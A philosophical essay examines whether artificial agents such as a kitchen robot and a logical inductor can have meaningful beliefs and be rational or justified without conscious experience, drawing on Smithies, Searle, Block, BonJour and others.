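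The machine only counts. If it also had to choose whether to pay 65 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on heads, and it wanted money, buying the ticket would rule out the interpretation that gives 5/8. This narrows the range of interpretations only because we assumed that the machine wants money, and an agent's preferences alone don't determine its credences.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) extends the consistency test to action by checking whether a system acts optimally given the beliefs and goal attributed to it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, develop a related idea inspired by Dennett. In their framework, a theorist observes how a system responds to every possible input and attributes to it a goal and beliefs about its environment. The attribution is permissible if, according to those beliefs, the system's behaviour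 maximises the probability of achieving the goal at least once. They prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, and that in general a system has many.

Suppose a robot has two presses to turn off an oven. One of two switches works, and the robot can't see which, or whether the oven is off. It presses A and then B. We might say that it began with a probability of 0.6 that A was the right switch. It has learned nothing from its first press, yet pressing B would not be the best choice for an agent with one press left and those same beliefs. McGregor and colleagues show that we may always update the attributed beliefs as if the agent had learned that it hadn't yet succeeded. The robot is then certain of B before its second press. They also show how to construct another permissible attribution, on which the robot conditions only on what it has sensed.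 (Both results assume that nothing limits its memory.)

A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 °C and 25 °C has beliefs in a similar sense. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds in such a task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as inputs arrive. These beliefs rule possibilities in or out instead of giving them probabilities. They may be trivial, and an observer who attributes a different goal to the agent may also attribute different beliefs. But Virgo and colleagues stress that the patterns that allow an interpretation are real features of the system.

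### Can experience fix the subject?

John Searle, in *Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science* (1990), argued that facts of this kind could never determine what a mental state is about. We always represent things in one way rather than another. Ana can want water without wanting H₂O if she has never heard of H₂O, although she would drink the same liquid either way. Searle thought that neither her behaviour nor her brain cells, described from the outside, could settle which she wanted. While she is asleep, he argued, only her brain's capacity to produce a conscious desire for water could settle it. He concluded that every genuinely intentional state is at least potentially conscious, which he called the connection principle. On this view, the kitchen robot behaves as if it had beliefs about milk, but it has none if its states could never become conscious.

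The argument generalizes too quickly from the liquid she drinks to everything she does. Someone who wants the liquid under the description "H₂O" will draw different conclusions and answer questions differently from someone who wants it under the description "water". A robot can also store separate sentences about "water" and "H₂O" and reason differently with each. Searle would reply that those conclusions and answers also need interpreting, which raises Putnam's problem again. Smithies also makes belief depend on consciousness, but rejects Searle's way of connecting them.

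Terence Horgan and John Tienson made a more direct case in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality* (2002). They argued that what it is like to be in a mental state is enough to give the state a certain kind of content, which they called phenomenal intentionality. A brain in a vat with exactly Ana's experiences would seem to itself to be standing in front of a fridge, and in that sense would represent a fridge, even if it had never had contact with one. They held that thoughts have such content too, so thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about collections of rabbit parts.

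Mendelovici gives colour as a case where this theory does better than its rivals. The way a surface reflects light reliably causes Ana's experience of blue, but she seems to see a simple colour, not a pattern of reflection. It is also hard to conceive of her having that experience without representing blue. If this is right, Ana's experience could rule out Putnam's swap, since thinking of a carton feels different from thinking of a kettle, but nothing similar would rule it out for the robot.

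Thoughts that involve little imagery are harder to explain. Mendelovici's example is the belief that the mental supervenes on the physical, which means roughly that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Someone who thinks this may experience only the word "supervenes", a picture of one thing above another and a vague sense of dependence. Mendelovici says the rest of the content comes from how the thinker is disposed to spell the thought out.

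Arithmetic looks similar. When Ana thinks of the whole numbers, she might picture "0, 1, 2" and have a sense of going on in the same way. If asked to spell this out, she could say that we reach every number from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times. But a non-standard model, which has extra elements beyond the ordinary whole numbers, can include an unusual reading of "finitely many". On that reading, an extra element $c$ counts as finite, and we reach it from 0 in $c$ steps. So spelling out the thought doesn't rule out the extra elements unless the experience already did.

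Saul Kripke raised a closely related doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. What makes it true that she meant addition by "plus", and not an operation that agrees with addition for smaller numbers but always gives 5 otherwise? Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition comes with a special feeling. He objected that she couldn't work out from a feeling, any more than from a headache, what answer to give to 68 + 57.

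A defender of phenomenal intentionality can reply that understanding "plus" is nothing like a headache, because its content is part of the experience. The defender may be right, but is asserting that experience picks out addition without explaining how. Experience also wouldn't obviously settle which reading of the coin-counting machine is correct. Even if the machine felt confident of heads, the feeling would have to be extraordinarily precise to make its credence 4/6 rather than 5/8.

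### Causes, functions, uses and interpreters

On causal theories of content, Ana's word "milk" is about milk because milk has played the right part in causing her to use it. A robot with a camera could meet the same condition. If coins produced the counting machine's inputs, that is a reason to say its states are about coins and not kitchens, but it isn't a reason to choose one prior over another. Causal theorists still have to explain mistakes. If white paint sometimes makes the robot store "milk", they need a reason to say that the word means milk and not "milk or white paint". Causal theories are least helpful for an inductor over Peano arithmetic, since numbers don't cause anything. The inductor's prices have causes, but these are proofs and calculations.

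Theories of biological function, such as Ruth Millikan's, explain mistakes better. A frog's brain state can represent a fly, even when a pellet sets it off, because responding to flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. The robot has no evolutionary history, but its designer's purposes might take the place of one. Virgo and colleagues leave open that evolution or a designer's intentions could favour one interpretation of a machine over another. If the designer chose a prior of Beta(2, 2), the counting machine's probability for heads is 5/8. Searle would say this meaning belongs to the designer.

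The closest thing to natural selection in an inductor is that its algorithm takes influence away from losing traders. Traders win or lose depending on what the deductive process proves, so if the prices have a function, it is arguably to anticipate proofs. That function would not require the sentences to be about the ordinary numbers.

A third approach starts from use. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, quotes a principle that J. T. Whyte developed from Ramsey's work. Roughly, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it prompts will satisfy the desires that helped to prompt them. If the robot wants to make milky coffee and its sentence prompts it to go to the fridge, the sentence's truth condition is that there is milk in the fridge, because that guarantees success. Like Stalnaker's definition of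 belief, the principle relies on desires, so it can't fix the content of beliefs and desires together, and it gives a logical inductor's sentences no truth conditions.

Use can also leave content rather imprecise. Parikh quotes Ramsey's remark that we can say a chicken believes a kind of caterpillar is poisonous, meaning only that it avoids eating such caterpillars after unpleasant experiences. Parikh thinks we should credit the chicken only with believing that eating them has bad consequences. An inductor uses its sentences in more detail, because it prices complicated proofs and conjectures, but non-standard models satisfy the same axioms.

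Interpretationists can accept some of this indeterminacy, since they already allow that two interpretations may fit equally well. Lewis added that some things are more natural referents for our words than others, which would favour the carton over the kettle and its contrived predicate. The same standard might favour the ordinary numbers for an inductor, and an interpreter can apply it without asking whether the agent feels anything. But since every system has some permissible interpretation, an interpretationist also has to say when an interpretation is useful enough to count as describing beliefs.

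### Human arithmetic

People who do arithmetic have much the same resources as the inductor, namely axioms, proofs, sums they can work out and a habit of going on in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor's failure to settle whether Peano arithmetic is consistent to a human philosopher's, since both leave open the possibility of non-standard numbers. The inductor does learn not to expect a contradiction in practice. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the inductor's confidence on day $n$ that no proof of up to $f(n)$ symbols contains a contradiction approaches certainty as $n$ grows.

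Mathematicians can rule out non-standard models by strengthening the induction axiom to cover every set of numbers, not only those that a formula can define. Richard Dedekind proved in the nineteenth century that, with this stronger axiom, the axioms fit only structures that match the ordinary numbers exactly. But the phrase "every set" has unintended interpretations too, so someone who doubts that we can pick out the ordinary numbers will also doubt that we can pick out all the sets of them.

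A theorem that Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 offers a different solution. It implies that no program can compute addition in a countable non-standard model whose elements are labelled with ordinary numbers. So if "plus" stands for an operation that Ana can carry out by following a method, the numbers she adds are the ordinary ones. A sceptic will object that a method has to finish in finitely many steps, and that we have used "finitely many" in its ordinary sense. The best answer is the one Lewis gave about causes. Ana's meaning depends on her actually adding, whether or not she can describe what she is doing in words that nobody could reinterpret.

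This answer works just as well for a formal agent, as long as a computer actually runs it, because the agent's programs also add. If the answer fails, feeling that she understands "and so on" does not obviously put Ana in a better position than the agent. Experience more plausibly explains how she can think about blue, or perhaps milk, than how she can think about numbers.

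## Could an agent without experience be rational or justified?

Smithies thinks belief depends on consciousness, but he doesn't think meaning does. He can grant that the kitchen robot's sentence is about milk even if the robot has no experiences, but on his view the robot would lack rationality. In *The Mental Lives of Zombies* (2012) and his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), he argues that only a conscious subject's representations can be reasonable or unreasonable, or give her a reason to think anything else. Beliefs have both features, so he concludes that an agent without experience has no beliefs.

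### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a conscious person in every physical and functional respect but has no experiences. Ana's zombie twin goes to the fridge and says "there's milk" when she does, and has the same brain activity, but experiences nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual assumption is that none of us is a zombie and that zombies can't exist in our world. Philosophers mostly argue about whether zombies are possible in some broader sense, because if they are, the physical facts don't guarantee consciousness. Smithies needs only the weaker claim that we can coherently imagine them.

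Some functionalists deny that we can even imagine the twin. If consciousness is a functional role, anything that works exactly as Ana does is conscious. Others, such as Ned Block, accept that we can imagine it and say that it has beliefs anyway. Block's example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, who has an artificial brain but works much as we do. Block says that we have no idea how to find out whether Data is conscious, but that Data clearly thinks, because his states play the right part in producing his behaviour. Smithies objects that beliefs show up in conscious judgements as well as in behaviour, and asks why a definition of belief should mention only the behaviour.

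Smithies allows zombies to represent things because of evidence about human vision. In the Titchener illusion, the circles around a coin make it look larger or smaller than it is, yet people who reach for it open their fingers to about the right width. A leading explanation is that one visual pathway produces the experience and another controls the hand. The representation that guides the hand is accurate when the experience is not, so it is hard to see how that representation could get its content from the experience. Smithies admits that he therefore needs another answer to the problem of unintended interpretations, and he suggests that Lewis's idea of natural referents might help.

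### Blindsight

People with blindsight have damage to the main visual area of the brain, and many report seeing nothing at all in part of their visual field. If someone shows them an X or an O there and makes them guess which it is, they are often right. Smithies summarises his argument about them in a blog post, *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*. It has four steps:

1. These patients don't form beliefs about the blind area directly from their unconscious visual information. They withhold belief until they learn that their guesses are reliable.
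2. This doesn't make them irrational. They have a problem with sight and not with reasoning.
3. If the unconscious information directly justified a belief, it would be less than fully rational to withhold that belief.
4. So the information doesn't directly justify a belief.

A blindsight patient who has learned that her guesses are usually right can infer from her inclination to guess X that there is probably an X. Smithies says her evidence is then the inclination and her record of accurate guesses, and that the unconscious seeing adds nothing to that evidence.

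Block also imagined a super-blindsighter, who doesn't need prompting and finds himself believing that there is an X. This removes the most obvious difference between him and a sighted person in what the visual information causes. Smithies thinks that the super-blindsighter would still do better to withhold this belief. He concludes that it is unjustified because the super-blindsighter has no experience of the X.

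Miyazono, in *Book Symposium*, objects that the steps are about different people. Actual patients may well believe they are blind in that area. Their unconscious information might then give them some justification, which this belief cancels. Smithies avoids the problem by stipulating that his patients have no opinion about their own reliability. But the evidence for the first step comes from actual patients, and if they had no opinion about their reliability, they might form beliefs just as the super-blindsighter does.

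Unconscious perception also seems to make some choices reasonable. A patient known as P.S., who was unaware of the left side of what she saw, looked at drawings of two houses, one with flames coming out of its left side. She said the houses were the same, but when asked which she would rather live in, she usually chose the one that wasn't burning. Berger argues in *Perceptual Consciousness Plays No Epistemic Role* that perception need not be conscious to provide evidence, and that being conscious isn't enough for it to do so. Smithies could reply that P.S. made a lucky choice which she couldn't have defended. It seems right that she couldn't have defended it, but a preference for houses without flames is what we would expect from someone responding sensibly to information.

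The strongest objection is that zombies are not much like people with blindsight. Howell, in a review of *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, points out that Ana's twin has states that do everything her visual experience does. Smithies says that experience justifies belief because it has "presentational force", meaning that it seems to put the milk itself in front of her, which imagining milk does not do. The twin's brain also treats seeing and imagining differently, and Howell asks why the twin's version of seeing couldn't justify beliefs by default. He suspects that when we try to imagine a creature without experience, we also take away some of what experience does, and end up picturing someone who is guessing.

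A reader in an online discussion of Smithies's chapter *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification* argued that the super-blindsighter's visual information could count as part of his point of view, because he can use it in reasoning even though he doesn't experience it.

### Reliability without experience

Most philosophers who think an agent without experience could have justified beliefs appeal to reliability. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Both the super-blindsighter and the zombie meet this condition.

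We have to adapt it for a logical inductor, because a price of 0.10 is neither true nor false. The obvious replacement is calibration, which requires that about a tenth of the sentences priced near 0.10 be true. But calibration alone is too easy to achieve. If a list alternates between "1 + 1 = 2" and "1 + 1 = 3", someone who prices every entry at 0.50 is perfectly calibrated without knowing which entries are true. An inductor couldn't do this forever, because a simple trader would exploit the pattern by buying every other sentence.

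The larger difficulty is that an inductor is sure to be calibrated only in the long run, and only if the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 0.10 converges. If it doesn't, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the proportion keeps returning to about a tenth, and it could be far from that in between. They also prove that we can change the prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. Suppose we price every sentence of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 0.99 for the first million days. We would still have a logical inductor, because traders would make a great deal of money but only a finite amount, and the criterion forbids only unlimited profits.

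So we can't tell how reliable an algorithm is on day 1,000 just from knowing that it is a logical inductor. A reliabilist who wanted to call that day's prices justified would have to look at the particular algorithm. If it had recently priced 10,000 sentences near 0.10 and about 1,000 of them turned out to be true, that would be good evidence that its process was reliable for sentences of that kind. But the evidence would come from its record, not from the theorems, and Garrabrant and colleagues say the theorems' guarantees come "with poor convergence bounds".

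### The clairvoyant

In 1980 Laurence BonJour argued that reliability isn't enough for justification. He imagined a man called Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but has no evidence that such a power is possible or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, though he can give no reason for the belief. A simple reliabilist has to say that the belief is justified. BonJour thought it was irrational, because as far as Norman can tell, it is an accident if the belief is true.

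Goldman replied that Norman should have reasoned that, if he had such a power, he would probably have found some sign of it by now. On this version of reliabilism, even a reliably formed belief is unjustified if another reliable method available to the person would have led them to give it up, as this reasoning would have led Norman to do.

A logical inductor is better placed than Norman because it can acquire a record of its own reliability, which he lacks. Its language can describe its own past prices, and its deductive process eventually proves which of the sentences about digits were true. It therefore comes to give a price near 1 to the sentence "about a tenth of the first 10,000 digit sentences that I priced near 0.10 are true", if that is what happened. The inductor doesn't use this sentence as a premise when it sets the next price, but the same record affects that price through the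 traders' budgets. In its first days, before many proofs have arrived, the inductor might at best be like Norman, reliable but without evidence of it, and it might just as easily be unreliable.

Norman, however, is conscious and presumably feels convinced, but he lacks a reason for his belief. His case therefore counts against the view that reliability alone is enough for justification, but it doesn't show that reasons have to involve experience. According to Smithies's view, which he calls phenomenal mentalism, what someone has justification to believe depends only on mental states defined by what they are like or what experiences they dispose her to have. Byrne, in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K*, points out that people who disagree with Smithies about a great deal can accept the "mentalism" part, including someone who thinks that a person's evidence is whatever she knows. Howell's proposal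 for zombies also falls between reliabilism and phenomenal mentalism, since it makes justification depend on how things are inside the agent and not on whether its methods are reliable.

A standard argument against reliabilism gives some reason to think that this middle ground is open to robots. If a demon gave Ana false experiences of a full fridge, she would still seem justified in believing that there was milk, although her eyes would no longer be reliable. Suppose, similarly, that a prankster feeds the robot's camera old footage of a full fridge. The robot updates as well as before, and its conclusion can seem just as reasonable. Smithies could answer that when we call the conclusion reasonable, we mean only that the robot is working properly.

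### Faulty or irrational?

A thermometer that shows 25 °C in a room at 19 °C fails a performance test, so we call it faulty, but nobody would call it irrational. If prices are subject only to this kind of test, calling them irrational is a figure of speech.

Smithies contrasts beliefs with subdoxastic states, such as our unconscious representations of grammar. Stich imagined someone who believes that if rule r is part of her grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Her language system stores r, but she won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because what the system stores doesn't combine with her beliefs. Smithies adds that she isn't irrational for not drawing the conclusion, though she would be if she believed r. He thinks something must explain this difference in the norms.

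Stich's own account of the difference between the states gives one explanation. Beliefs combine freely with one another in inference, while subdoxastic states work in separate systems. Smithies tests this in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* by pulling inference and consciousness apart:

- Suppose she is disposed to judge consciously that r, but never combines r with her other beliefs. She should still conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, so r is a belief despite its isolation.
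- Suppose r does combine with her beliefs and leads her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but when she considers r she isn't disposed to judge that it is true. Then she shouldn't draw the conclusion, so r is not a belief despite its integration.

The second case doesn't transfer easily to the robot. The woman is irrational because r leads her to one of her conclusions but has no effect on what she judges when she thinks about r, so a functionalist can say that r is not fully integrated. The robot's sentence "there is milk in the fridge" affects everything it could affect, including what the robot says when asked about milk, so the robot has no conflict like the one that made the woman's inference look bad. Smithies would answer that what the robot says doesn't express a judgement, since it has no conscious episodes, but a functionalist who doubts that judgement must be conscious has no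 reason to accept this.

In the inductor, the traders' budgets are the better match for subdoxastic states. They help to produce the prices, and nobody would call it inconsistent for two traders with opposite rules to have money at the same time. The prices themselves do have to fit together. Garrabrant and colleagues describe traders as able to "exploit markets that have irrational beliefs", and a functionalist can build an argument on this:

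1. Exploitable prices are irrational.
2. Prices can be irrational in this way only if doxastic norms apply to them.
3. Every mental state to which doxastic norms apply is a belief.
4. So the prices are beliefs.

Smithies himself uses the third step as a premise when he argues that feelings of conviction are beliefs, so he would have to object earlier in the argument. He can say that "irrational" in the first step is a term from the theory of markets and means only that someone could make unlimited money. He also accepts that unconscious computations have standards of their own. A visual system can compute the wrong shape from the light on the retina, and its computation is sensitive to what its representations are about, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was reasonable. He can also deny that the prices are mental states, which the third step requires them to be.

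This reply is convincing about the logical induction criterion, which applies to an infinite sequence of prices. On day 1,000 the inductor might price "there is milk" at 0.80 and "there is no milk" at 0.30 without violating the criterion, whereas Ana would be irrational as soon as she held those credences. So the criterion is closer to a performance test on an algorithm than to a norm on a belief. But we can also apply the probability axioms to a single day's prices, and these two violate them. Unlike a thermometer reading, which can only be wrong about the temperature, a price can also be inconsistent with other prices, and the inductor tends to correct such inconsistencies because of how the sentences are related. This makes the comparison with a thermometer misleading, though it doesn't prove that doxastic norms apply.

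Raleigh's *Comments on Smithies* gives a further argument for the functionalist. Smithies accepts that zombies have representations because we need representations to explain what zombies do. Raleigh argues that we would need rationality too, because to make sense of zombie lawyers, jurors and scientists, we would have to say that some used their evidence better than others. If someone objects that this is only "rationality*", an imitation of rationality, Raleigh sees no reason not to say that zombies only "represent*" as well. Smithies could reply that such explanations describe patterns in zombies' behaviour without showing that zombies have reasons of their own for what they do.

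### Why experience would matter

Smithies takes the link between consciousness and rationality to be basic, but he supports it with an argument about reflection. On this argument, a belief is rational, roughly, if it would survive an ideal process of critical reflection. To reflect on a state, we must have introspective access to it, and he thinks it plausible that we have this access only to states that are conscious or defined by their relation to consciousness. Mărășoiu (2016), in *Rationality, Consciousness and Cognition*, largely accepts the link but argues that reflection is the wrong way to support it.

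Smithies adds that justification without such access would allow very odd beliefs that he thinks nobody could be justified in holding. If unconscious information could justify the super-blindsighter in believing that there is an X, without justifying any belief about that justification, he could be justified in believing "there is an X, and I have no justification to believe that there is".

A logical inductor avoids something similar without having experiences. In the long run, it never becomes confident of a sentence like "φ is true, and my price for φ today is below 0.30". If its price for φ is clearly above 0.30, it gives the second half of the sentence a price near 0, so the whole sentence also gets a price near 0. Otherwise its price for φ is at most about 0.30, and its price for the whole sentence can't be much higher than that.

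This sentence is about prices, not whether they are justified, so Smithies can say it is irrelevant. But it still shows that an agent can keep its opinions in line with an accurate picture of them without feeling anything. To exclude such an agent, he has to claim that only experience can give a subject the right kind of access to her own states. Raleigh raises a difficulty for that claim too. If Ana's zombie twin is conceivable, it says "I'm in pain" because of exactly the same physical causes as Ana. The pain itself then seems to make no difference to what Ana says or thinks about it, and it is hard to see how her belief could be based on the pain. One answer, from David Chalmers, is that the pain is part of her belief and doesn't need to cause it.

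### Answering for a belief, and having something at stake

Smithies thinks we hold one another accountable for meeting the standards of rationality, and that we may respond with blame or resentment when someone falls short. On his view this depends on experience, since those standards apply to a person's attitude only because of how it disposes her to feel. A functionalist can say that being accountable means being able to give reasons and change one's mind. If Ben tells the kitchen robot that the carton is empty, and it checks, withdraws its claim and explains that it had seen only the outside of the carton, it has been accountable in this sense. A bare logical inductor can't do this, because it has no way to reply to anyone.

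Groups provide a real test case. Overgaard and Salice, in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, argue that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to make a corresponding conscious judgement. On this view, if groups aren't conscious, a company doesn't literally have beliefs. Yet courts hold companies responsible for what they say in their financial accounts. Either something can be answerable for a claim it doesn't believe, or the people who work at the company are really the ones answerable. Similarly, someone who relied on the robot's report might blame the robot's manufacturer.

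Whether an agent has interests is a separate question from whether its beliefs are justified. If the robot wrongly gives a probability of 0.97 to there being milk, Ana misses her coffee. *Consciousness and its place in epistemology*, a review of Smithies's book, mentions the view that creatures matter because they can be conscious. On that view, a robot that feels nothing has no interests, however well it reasons, while an animal that could suffer would matter even if it had no beliefs. Someone who thinks an agent's interests lie in getting what it wants could disagree, if wanting is a functional role, as it is for Lewis and Stalnaker. The robot would then have an interest in making the coffee, and its mistake would be bad for it as well as for Ana. A logical inductor has no wants or feelings, so on either view a wrong probability isn't bad for it.
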